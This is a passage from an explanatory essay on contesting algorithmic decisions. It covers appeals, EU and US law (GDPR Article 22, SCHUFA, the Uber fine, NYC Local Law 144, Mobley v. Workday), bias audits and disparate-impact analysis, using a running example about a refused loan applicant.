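2. It states its grounds. Her score was 72%, the bar is 80%, and her debts lowered her score the most.
3. It gives her access to her file, where she finds the car loan still listed as open and no mention of her stay in hospital.
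4. Her appeal goes to an independent reviewer, who took no part in the refusal and doesn't report to the people who did. The reviewer can consider facts that the model never had.
5. The reviewer applies a standard of review, which determines what she is looking for and what would count as a good objection.
6. She answers by a deadline. Thirty days might suit a car loan but would be too long for a family whose benefits have stopped, unless the payments continue during the appeal.
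7. If Marta is right, the reviewer orders a remedy. The bank corrects the file, reruns the application and, if she now qualifies, lends her the money.
8. The reviewer keeps a record of what she considered and why she decided as she did. Others can then check whether she really examined the case, and the bank can notice if many people raise the same objection.

Reviewers would have to hear Marta's objection to the 80% at step 5. They can apply at least four standards, and each allows more of her objections to succeed than the one before.

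| What the reviewer asks | Objections that can succeed |
|---|---|
| Was the data right, and did staff follow the policy? | The car loan is closed, or staff ignored her guarantor |
| What does the policy require, given all the evidence? | Also, her missed payments came from a hospital stay that is over |
| Should the bank make an exception for her? | Also, refusing her would do unusually great harm |
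| Is the policy justified? | Also, 80% is too high for everyone, or the bank shouldn't use the model |

A reviewer who asks only the first question would have to dismiss Marta's objection to the bar, even if she were independent, prompt and thorough. The remedy must also match the standard, because a reviewer who can only correct a file can do little about a bar she finds unjustified.

### Designing systems that stay open to intervention

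An appeal is much easier if the deployer planned for it. Kars Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), reviewed research on contestable systems and drew out five features that such a system should have:

- safeguards that limit what the system can do alone, such as a second system run by outsiders that sends cases to a person when the two systems disagree
- controls that let staff correct or override a decision, or add context that the data lacks
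- explanations that cover why the organisation considers the decision a good one, as well as how the system reached it
- a way to request human review
- tools and documents that let outsiders examine the whole system

Alfrink and colleagues stress that a human reviewer needs more information than the system had, as well as the power to reverse its decision. The reviewer should also respond to the person's argument, not just let her state it, so that the two can have an exchange. They also discuss the danger that appeals shift the work of finding mistakes onto the people harmed by them. Representatives could help, as could letting people talk directly to the decision maker instead of sending forms.

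The framework also has six practices. Before building anything, the deployer assesses the likely harm and settles who will be able to contest what. It involves the people affected in the design, tests the system during development, and monitors it after release, using appeals to learn what is going wrong. It trains the staff who use the system, and it accepts outside oversight. Several of these practices come before any decision about a particular person, because people can only appeal choices that have already been made. At Marta's bank, the easiest time to argue about the 80% was before the credit committee approved it.

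Some of this is ordinary record keeping, since a reviewer can't reconstruct the decision to refuse Marta unless the bank has kept the model version, her data and the rules in force that day. The framework draws its ideas from a small number of papers, though, and Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of those papers describe measures nobody has tested in practice.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

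*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces Europe's rule to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. The rule is now Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that affect a person's legal position or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, the law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

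European regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. Their guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token review", so a decision still falls under the rule if an employee approves every score.

The case is harder when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders decided whom to refuse. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. People can therefore contest the score with the agency, even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

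This helps with a wrong score but may split a dispute about values between two companies. If Marta's bank bought its scores from an agency, she could ask the agency to reconsider her 72%. But the bank, not the agency, sets the cutoff, and it could say that an employee made the final decision, so that Article 22 doesn't cover the bank's part.

### The Uber fine

Of the cases here, the one with the most money at stake began when 171 French Uber drivers complained through a human rights group to the French regulator. That regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the European Data Protection Board.

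Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low, and it closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The regulator found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

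The case shows that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive. But according to the EDPB's summary, the regulator objected to how Uber made the decisions, not to the minimum rating it demanded. A company could presumably comply by having trained staff consider each case and apply the same minimum. Some drivers would keep their accounts because a person would notice a malicious review or a false fraud alert, but this wouldn't help a driver who thinks the minimum is too high for everyone. The incidents also took place between 2018 and 2022, so even a successful complaint came far too late to replace a lost month's income.

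### Credit refusals since November 2026

A newer EU right, from a consumer credit directive that has applied since 20 November 2026, is closer to Marta's situation. La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) describes how it works in France. If a lender refuses someone credit after an assessment that used automated processing, it must tell her so and inform her of her right to human intervention and how to contest the decision. She can ask for a clear explanation, give her own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

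Unlike Article 22, this right applies whenever automated processing played a part in assessing whether the borrower could repay, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. This is a considerable improvement for borrowers, because a bank can't avoid the right by putting a loan officer at the end of the process.

However, the lender carries out the review itself and can still refuse. La Pause Info suggests using the right when the refusal doesn't fit the information supplied, or when the lender has overlooked a recent change. Marta's objections about her car loan and her recovery from illness are of this sort. When she gives her point of view, she can also say that 80% is too high. The lender must let her say this, but it could answer that her score is still 72%.

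### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to EU digital law. Its AI part is already in force, but a separate part, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. The Commission's version would have replaced the person's right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which a company may make one. It would also have settled an argument about contracts by making it irrelevant whether a person could have made the decision. At present, a bank whose loan officers could assess an application may struggle to show that automating the decision is "necessary" for the contract.

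EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality. The member states then revised the text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early version that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026), from May, seems to be a compromise. It again starts from the person's right, but still lets a company automate a decision even if a human could make it.

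Both versions leave people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, so the change would mainly affect how freely a bank may automate, and much less what Marta can do afterwards. Changes to the right of access to personal data could matter more to her appeal. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse or charge for some access requests, including those made for purposes other than data protection. EDRi warned that this would weaken a central means of uncovering discrimination. In May, the Council of the EU narrowed the proposal to requests where the company can demonstrate an abusive intention. If a bank could refuse because Marta wanted her file for an appeal, she would be stuck at step 3.

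None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The two then have to agree on a final text.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain loosened its rule on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles. Rijo explains that companies may now make significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. A company therefore needs less justification for leaving the first decision to a machine, but the safeguards still include information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

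Businesses must comply with California's regulations on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision making in areas such as lending, housing, work and health care. A business must generally let people opt out, but it may instead choose to offer an appeal to a human reviewer who considers the person's information and has the authority to overturn the decision. There are further exceptions to the opt-out requirement for some hiring and admissions tools.

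Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on the same day. It gives people a right to correct personal data and a route to human review, but the right of correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. An applicant in Colorado could correct a record that shows a closed loan as open. If she thought her score of 72% was a poor prediction, she would have to raise that in the review.

How useful the review is will depend partly on the state's detailed rules, which were still in draft in October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the draft by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student. She argues that a rejected job applicant learns little from hearing that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer says that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the record, how the employer applied its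 requirement, and its conclusion. Thornhill also asks for reviewers with the authority to change the decision, protection from avoidable harm during the review, and records, made during the review, of what the reviewer considered. These would all make an appeal stronger, but her list of things to question leaves out whether the job really needs twelve months' experience.

| Rule | What a person can do | What happens to a challenge to the standard |
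|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Get human intervention, give her view and contest a fully automated decision | The article doesn't exclude it, but doesn't require the deployer to reconsider the standard |
| EU consumer credit right | Get an explanation and a review when automation played a part | The lender can hear it and still apply its own policy |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Respond, get human intervention and contest the decision | Much the same as under Article 22 |
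| California's regulations | Opt out, or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision | The reviewer can change her result, but needn't review the policy |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Correct personal data and seek human review | She can't use the right of correction against a score, and the correction right doesn't reach the standard |

### Can a reviewer do more than confirm the policy?

Critics of this view can argue that even a review that works at every step will not help a person who objects to the policy itself. The reviewer at Marta's bank reads the whole file, corrects the car loan if necessary and considers the hospital stay. If the score is still 72% and the policy still requires 80%, the reviewer has to confirm the refusal, because she must follow the same policy as the model. An appeal may even make things worse by making it look as if a person has approved the 80% requirement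 when nobody has really considered it.

Going to court doesn't necessarily solve this. A contribution to Verfassungsblog points out that court remedies generally concern how a decision affects specific individuals, not groups or society. A judge may decide whether the bank treated Marta lawfully without asking whether its threshold is sensible.

Defenders of appeals can reply that an organisation could, for example, let its reviewers depart from the policy. British public law has a similar principle. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that a public body with discretion may adopt a policy, provided that it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A bank could adopt the same principle voluntarily. Its reviewer might then lend to Marta at 72% because she needs a car to keep her job, so refusing her would do more harm than usual.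 The reviewer would in effect give the harm of refusal more weight in Marta's case than the policy does.

The drawback is that two people with the same score may get different answers, depending on who appeals and who hears the case. An articulate applicant may do better than a needier one. Requiring written reasons and setting a lower limit, say 70%, would reduce the problem but not remove it. Exceptions also don't help people who never appeal.

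The reviewer could instead refer the policy to someone who can change it. Courts in the EU do this when a case depends on a question of EU law. The German court in the SCHUFA dispute and the Austrian court in CK's case both sent their questions to the Court of Justice and then had to apply the answers. Similarly, a bank's reviewer could send Marta's objection to the credit committee, which would have to give a reasoned answer by a fixed date.

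A bank might prefer to keep these powers apart because their effects differ in scale. Suppose it has refused 1,000 people with scores of 72%, and 50 of them appeal. If the profit on a repaid loan counts as 1, the earlier figures give an average loss of 0.40 on each loan to this group. Granting all 50 exceptions would cost the bank 20. Lowering the minimum score to 70% would cost it 400 for this group alone, because the 950 who didn't appeal would also get loans. The bank could reasonably let one reviewer grant exceptions but require a committee to lower the minimum score.

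Referral, unlike making exceptions, has the weakness that the committee receiving Marta's objection is probably the one that chose 80%. The Court of Justice, by contrast, is independent of the companies whose conduct it judges. The bank could send the question to an outside ombudsman, but few banks would volunteer to let an outsider set their lending policy. Either power is also less useful if few people appeal or if reviewers are unwilling to disagree with the machine. None of the five laws in the table expressly requires a deployer to give its reviewers the power to refer a policy upward. California's comes closest to requiring that reviewers be able to depart from a policy, but a business could read "authority to overturn the decision" as covering only decisions that misapply its policy.

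## The view that rules must be published, audited and open to group challenge

An appeal at Marta's bank can correct a false record or win her an exception, but a reviewer who has to apply the 80% bar can't tell her whether it is fair. Some people conclude that individual cases are the wrong place to look for a system's values. They want deployers to publish their rules, auditors to check how those rules work across many people, and groups to challenge the results together.

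### Why one applicant can't see the pattern

Suppose an employer's screening software sends 45% of men and 30% of women to interview. It rejects 70 of every 100 women, but would have rejected 55 if it had accepted women at the same rate as men. So 15 of the 70 missed an interview because of the gap, and none of the 70 can tell whether she is one of the 15. Her file may be accurate, and the reason in her rejection letter may be true. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) considers whether research on fair and explainable AI can answer the question in its title for the person affected. In this example, a rejected woman's own file would not contain enough information to answer it.

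The health-cost algorithm was similar. Obermeyer and colleagues found its flaw by comparing about 50,000 patients, each of whose records could have been correct.

Individual appeals also come late, because people can contest a bad decision only after it has been made about them. After a workshop with officials, companies and advocates, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommended in *Challenging the Machine* that American government agencies notify the public before adopting an automated system, so that people can challenge the whole system before it treats large numbers of them unfairly. They also recommended individual appeals.

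### The argument that algorithms make trade-offs explicit

Even developers can struggle to explain their software, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that a well-regulated algorithm is easier to question than a person, who may lie about his reasons and whose decision nobody can rerun.

They separate the program that scores applicants from the program that produced it, which they call the trainer. People choose the outcome the trainer will predict, its inputs and its sample of past cases. The trainer then produces the scoring program more or less mechanically. An investigator can therefore trace a gap between groups to one of these choices, or conclude that it reflects differences that existed before anyone applied. She can ask how large the gap would have been if the firm had predicted a different outcome. She can also retrain the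 model from the same data, and if her version predicts much better than the firm's, the firm may have tampered with its model or built it carelessly.

The part of the argument that matters most for encoded values concerns trade-offs. One of the paper's examples is a firm that hires security guards and finds that those with more than 30 years' experience do less well, so its algorithm disadvantages older applicants. The firm doesn't have to choose between this ranking and none at all. It can produce a series of rankings with smaller and smaller gaps and see what each would cost. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

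| Older applicants' hiring rate as a share of younger applicants' | Average predicted performance of those hired |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80.0 |
| 0.67 | 79.8 |
| 0.80 | 79.2 |
| 1.00 | 77.0 |

If the firm uses the second ranking and calls it a business necessity, its critics can reply that moving to the third would reduce performance by less than 1%. Moving to the fourth would reduce it by about 3.5%, so the firm could more easily defend refusing that change. Marta's bank could publish a similar table showing the profit and the number of good payers refused at each possible bar. The bank could then no longer present its 80% bar as a technical fact. The table wouldn't settle which bar is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't think an algorithm can settle such questions.

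Outsiders can audit an algorithm only if the firm stores the training data, the chosen outcome and the model, and lets them examine and experiment with all three. These conditions often don't hold. Kleinberg and colleagues think the law must require them, and warn that unregulated algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now. They accept that keeping records could be expensive, but note that after the 2008 crash, American law made firms record every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market. Public agencies' systems are particularly hard to audit because agencies often buy them from companies that want to keep the workings secret.

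*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) questions whether algorithms can "precisely quantify" trade-offs between society's goals. The health-cost case supports this doubt. Giving more places to Black patients seemed to involve a trade-off when measured by spending, but not when measured by chronic illness. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from the choice of target, and a trade-off can be quantified exactly using the wrong target.

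The data can also mislead in ways the table does not show. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by competent women, so the only women he hires are those who interviewed badly. If interviews predict performance, a model trained on his hires will underrate women, and the table will overstate how much performance would fall if the employer hired more of them. And an employer who has only given a language model a vague instruction has not chosen an outcome that anyone can inspect.

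### Testing a decision against a written norm

Publishing the rule makes some challenges much easier to check. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave might learn from an ordinary explanation that "career breaks" counted against her. If she can read the rule, she can object that it penalises parents, and the lender can add an exception. A regulator could make the same objection without waiting for an applicant to complain.

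*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a procedure in which every contestable system would have a formal specification, called a compliance contract. The organisation's developers and lawyers list the laws and policies that apply, translate them into concrete norms, and write the norms in a language that a computer can check. They then discuss the result with others inside the organisation and, where possible, with users and regulators. When someone contests a decision, the organisation tests it against the contract. This requires a log of relevant events as well as the records that any review needs.

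Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first replied that the algorithm had acted on its own, but the German competition authority rejected this defence. It cleared the airline because the cheaper seats had sold out and prices in each fare class were comparable to those of earlier years. The researchers turn "comparable" into a norm that prices in a fare class may differ by no more than 30% from their five-year average for the same route and day. A program can check this instantly, but it could check a 10% limit just as easily, and that limit could have led to a different verdict, so whoever writes the norm makes an ethical choice.

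*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* describes Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate, published in 2021, as an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. A person can argue that a norm counts against the decision, and the organisation can answer with a norm that supports it. However, Algocate needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of how strong each argument is.

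*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an exchange could go. A bank tells an applicant that she can't have a youth loan because she is over 18. She answers that the bank makes an exception for unemployed people under 25. The bank produces her identity card, which shows she is 26. Each argument defeats the previous one, and whoever runs out of strong enough arguments loses. People could also argue from values, for example that a decision isn't fair, but somebody has to decide how much such an argument weighs against a written policy. Dignum and colleagues accept that people should be able to contest even the list of permitted arguments.

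Full specifications are hard to write. Words like "fair" and "comparable" need numbers before a program can apply them, and policies have exceptions that nobody thinks of until a case comes up, such as a hospital stay. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on facts outside the system, which is truer of airline fares than of medical need. Some norms apply only to many decisions taken together. If the bank promises to approve the same share of good payers in each group, no single refusal breaks that promise, so only a check across many people could reveal a breach.

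### Registers and impact assessments

A public register lists the automated systems an organisation uses and what they are for. *Transparency as design publicity* argues that organisations should also declare the choices behind the design. The people responsible would have to state what they considered relevant, so that the public can debate it and press them to revise it, but they wouldn't have to convince everyone. For Marta's bank, this would mean publishing the 80%, the target variable, any fairness constraint and its reasons for each.

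In practice, registers contain less. New York City agencies report their algorithmic tools every year, and the 2026 report listed a record number. But City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city still had no complete inventory, partly because agencies decide what to report. The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns. City law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, with a complaints process among its tasks. In July, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but by late August the city had announced nothing more about the office's work.

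Spain requires more detail but covers fewer people. Rijo (2026) reports in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* that since 5 October 2026 employers have had to inform workers in writing of any automated system that helps decide their pay, hours, promotion or dismissal. The notice must explain the system's criteria and operating rules, and a general reference to the law isn't enough. Existing staff can ask for this information, and employers must provide it within 30 working days. The decree covers employees, so job applicants rejected by the software receive no notice under it.

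The EU's AI Act combines a public database of high-risk systems with a duty to think about harm in advance. Under Article 27, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so it would cover Marta's bank. The bank would have to describe:

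- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

It would then send the results to the regulator. Article 27 falls within the duties that the amending law postponed to 2 December 2027.

Marta would probably gain little from this. Public authorities have to put a summary of their assessment in the database, but a private bank doesn't. The Act's preamble suggests that deployers could consult representatives of the people affected, but Article 27 doesn't require it. The bank must identify the risk of wrongly refusing people, but it needn't explain why its bar strikes the right balance. *“Just” Algorithms* (2021) proposes something closer to what she wants, a justification statement in which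 the organisation must prove that its system is not unfair or discriminatory. An impact assessment could supply the material for that statement.

### How an audit works

The most common kind of audit in American hiring checks for disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than another. For the employer in the first example, the audit would go roughly like this.

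1. The auditor decides what to examine. Here it is the software's choice of whom to interview over one year.
2. She collects the decisions and the sex of each applicant. There were 200 men and 200 women.
3. She works out each group's selection rate. The software picked 90 men, or 45%, and 60 women, or 30%.
4. She divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. For women this is 30 / 45, or 0.67.
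5. She compares the ratio with a standard. Under the four-fifths rule, which American agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is usually evidence of adverse impact. At a men's rate of 45%, women would need a rate of 36%, or 12 more interviews.
6. She checks whether chance could explain the gap. With 200 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by luck only about once in 500 times. With 20 in each group, 9 men against 6 women would give the same ratio and prove very little.
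7. She looks for the cause. The employer then has to change the system or defend it.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so a ratio below 0.80 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't rule it out.

The auditor also needs information that many employers prefer not to hold, such as applicants' protected characteristics. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that uses these characteristics but keeps them strictly separate from the data given to the scoring model. When nobody has recorded them, auditors have to look for other signs. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an unsupervised tool that searches for clusters of people with unusual results without knowing their ethnicity. Someone must still work out what the people in a cluster have in common.

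### Choosing the measure

The impact ratio compares how often different groups get a favourable decision. If a benefits office approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.97 and the office passes easily. But it refuses 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, so people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused. Whether the office looks fair depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals, and someone who cares most about wrongful refusals will want her to count refusals.

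In the earlier lending example, the bank treated good payers in both groups equally, and approved applicants in both groups repaid equally often. But its approval rates of 71% and 53% give a ratio of 0.75, so it would fail the four-fifths rule. An auditor who applies that rule chooses equal approval rates over two other ideas of fairness, perhaps without noticing.

When a tool produces scores, regulators must also choose how to compare them across groups. New York City first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for an AI auditing company, argue in *Local Law 144* that both measures can miss bias because neither covers the whole range of scores. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, with 50 of each above the median. The city's second measure gives a ratio of 1.00,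 which means parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women's impact ratio for interviews is 4 / 16, or 0.25.

An audit's result also depends on which groups it compares. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 White men, 30 of 100 White women, 30 of 100 Black men and 50 of 100 Black women. An audit that checks sex and race separately would find no disparity, because men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and White applicants. Yet the selection rate for White women and Black men is only 0.60 times that of the other two groups.

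### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person, weakens the defence that a gap found in an audit is needed for accuracy. Such models can also select groups at different rates, so another model may be just as accurate with a smaller gap.

A developer can look for a model with a smaller gap between groups by training many models with different inputs, settings and random starting points. She discards those that predict noticeably worse than the best and compares the gaps in selection rates among the rest. Three models might each be right 80% of the time and select 40% of men, but select 27%, 31% and 34% of women. Their impact ratios are 0.68, 0.78 and 0.85, so the employer could adopt the third without losing accuracy. The developer should confirm the result on new data, because among hundreds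 of models, one may look fair on one sample by luck.

The hospital data showed that changing the target variable can do more than changing the model. The choice of inputs matters too. Kleinberg and colleagues describe managers whose ratings are informative about men but who give every woman the lowest mark. A model that doesn't include sex as an input has to treat all the ratings alike, so it underrates women. Adding sex could let the model learn to ignore women's ratings, though discrimination law may not allow this.

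American employment law gives legal weight to the search for less discriminatory alternatives. A group first shows that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the group can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparate impact. But rejected applicants rarely have the data to build that alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore have to search for alternatives before they deploy a system, since they can do so at reasonable cost.

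People can still disagree about how much accuracy an employer should give up. If a fourth model had a ratio of 0.95 and were right 79% of the time, someone would have to decide whether to give up one percentage point of accuracy for it. The search also concerns gaps between groups, so a model that closed every gap could still refuse Marta at 72%.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known test of mandatory audits. Since July 2023, employers have had to commission a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two, but it needn't cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer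 can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

Few employers published aud reports or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a tool it covers. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. An employer with an embarrassing ratio could say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

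The city's own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's review of the law's first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

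The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Better call routing will help only a little, because a rejected candidate cannot know that an audit is missing or its ratios are wrong. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), written for employers, similarly argues that structured reviews are often the only way to detect violations. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

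So the New York results are better evidence of weak enforcement than of how well audits work in general. The law's design also contributed, because it let employers decide for themselves whether it covered them and attached no consequence to a bad ratio.

### Who audits, and what they can see

Local Law 144 disqualifies auditors who helped build or use the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be less thorough. Having a regulator assign auditors, or pay them from a fee on deployers, would reduce this problem, as would publishing the full report.

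The law also leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or whether she examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An employer could pass an audit of the tool's scores even if its recruiters ignored high-scoring women. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems they met while building software for these audits, including unreliable data and limits on which groups the audits cover.

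Some auditors go beyond the required analysis of disparate impact. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds governance and risk assessment. This matters because the value choices an auditor can identify depend on what she has access to. If she has only the decisions and each person's group, she can calculate impact ratios. If she can also run the model, she can find the threshold, as an applicant with test queries could. She needs the training data or documentation to learn the target variable, and the committee's papers to learn why the bank settled on 80%.

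Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organisations should record the whole process, from the first idea for the system to its consequences, including what people decided and what the software did. An auditor could then discover that the bank had never discussed the harm of wrongly refusing good payers.

### Disparate-impact law

Disparate-impact law is one of the few ways outsiders can force a deployer to defend a standard. If the 80% bar excluded a much larger share of women than men, the bank would have to justify the bar itself. European law on indirect discrimination similarly requires a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group to have a legitimate aim and be necessary to achieve it. EU law also lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of a group over breaches of the GDPR or the AI Act. But Marta can't use discrimination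 law to challenge the bar if it affects all groups equally.

The American version has lost much of its federal support. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, then decided to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims in court under the employment laws, but they now have much less government help in finding the money and evidence to do so.

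Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the law also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for such groups and requires employers to tell workers about the AI, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on notice. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut won't be able to blame an automated tool as a defense, though courts may consider their testing for bias. Connecticut's legislators dropped an earlier requirement to tell people the main reasons for an adverse decision.

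### Mobley v. Workday

The most important group challenge so far is the California case against Workday. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. One of his more than 100 rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. This would have been weak evidence against a single employer. But because so many of his applications went through Workday's software, he could see part of a pattern that usually only an auditor sees.

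Mobley sued in 2023. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions, so discrimination law for employers didn't apply to it. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when it screens out candidates. This matters for encoded values because the vendor makes many of the choices, and a ruling against Workday could affect every employer that relies on those choices.

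In May 2025 the court let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action for people aged 40 or older whom the system had failed to recommend since September 2020. They have to opt in, unlike members of an ordinary class action. Workday objected that the group could be enormous, since employers had rejected some 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The judge didn't think the size of the alleged harm was a reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The central question is whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on older applicants. No member could answer that from her own file, and New York's audits wouldn't help because they don't cover age.

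The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate, and the age claims may be difficult to win. Two federal appeals courts outside California have held that this part of the age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants. Employers also have an easier defence than in race or sex cases, because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court has said that this test, unlike business necessity, doesn't depend on whether a less harmful alternative existed. Proof that Workday could have used an equally accurate model with a smaller gap might therefore not be enough to win the age claims.

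## The view that the people governed should choose the values

Another view is that the people governed by a system should help choose its values before it makes any decisions, much as voters help choose the laws that bind them. A lawsuit can make a deployer defend a standard that hurts one group more than another, and an audit can reveal the harm it does, but neither gives Marta a say in the standard her bank sets.

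### Whose values should count?

The simplest answer is that the bank should choose, provided it obeys the law, because it bears the losses when borrowers default and an applicant who dislikes its policy can try another bank. But applicants have less choice if most lenders buy their scores from the same agency, or if the deployer is a welfare office with no competitors. The law also leaves a lot open, including how much weight a bank should give to the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid.

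Letting the people affected choose the values gives the decision to those with the most at stake, who often know things the bank doesn't. But the people affected include the savers whose money the bank lends and the borrowers whose interest covers its losses, as well as the applicants. If only applicants voted, they might choose an approval threshold that left the savers and other borrowers paying for the defaults.

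Citizens at large could choose the values through their representatives, which seems natural for a benefit that taxpayers fund. But few voters will ever apply for it, so a majority could easily approve a system that treats recipients badly. In Amsterdam, around 35,000 of more than 900,000 residents received welfare at the end of 2024.

Others think it matters less who votes than whether the deployer can justify the values to everyone, whoever proposed them.

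### Reasons that everyone could accept

The Oxford researcher Reuben Binns defended this view in 2018. He imagines a bank that has to justify its scoring system to an applicant it has refused. The bank replies that its model predicted past defaults well, and she answers that other people's defaults are no reason to refuse her. Always applying the bank's standards would make the exchange a formality, while always applying hers would let her reject even the most accurate and careful system.

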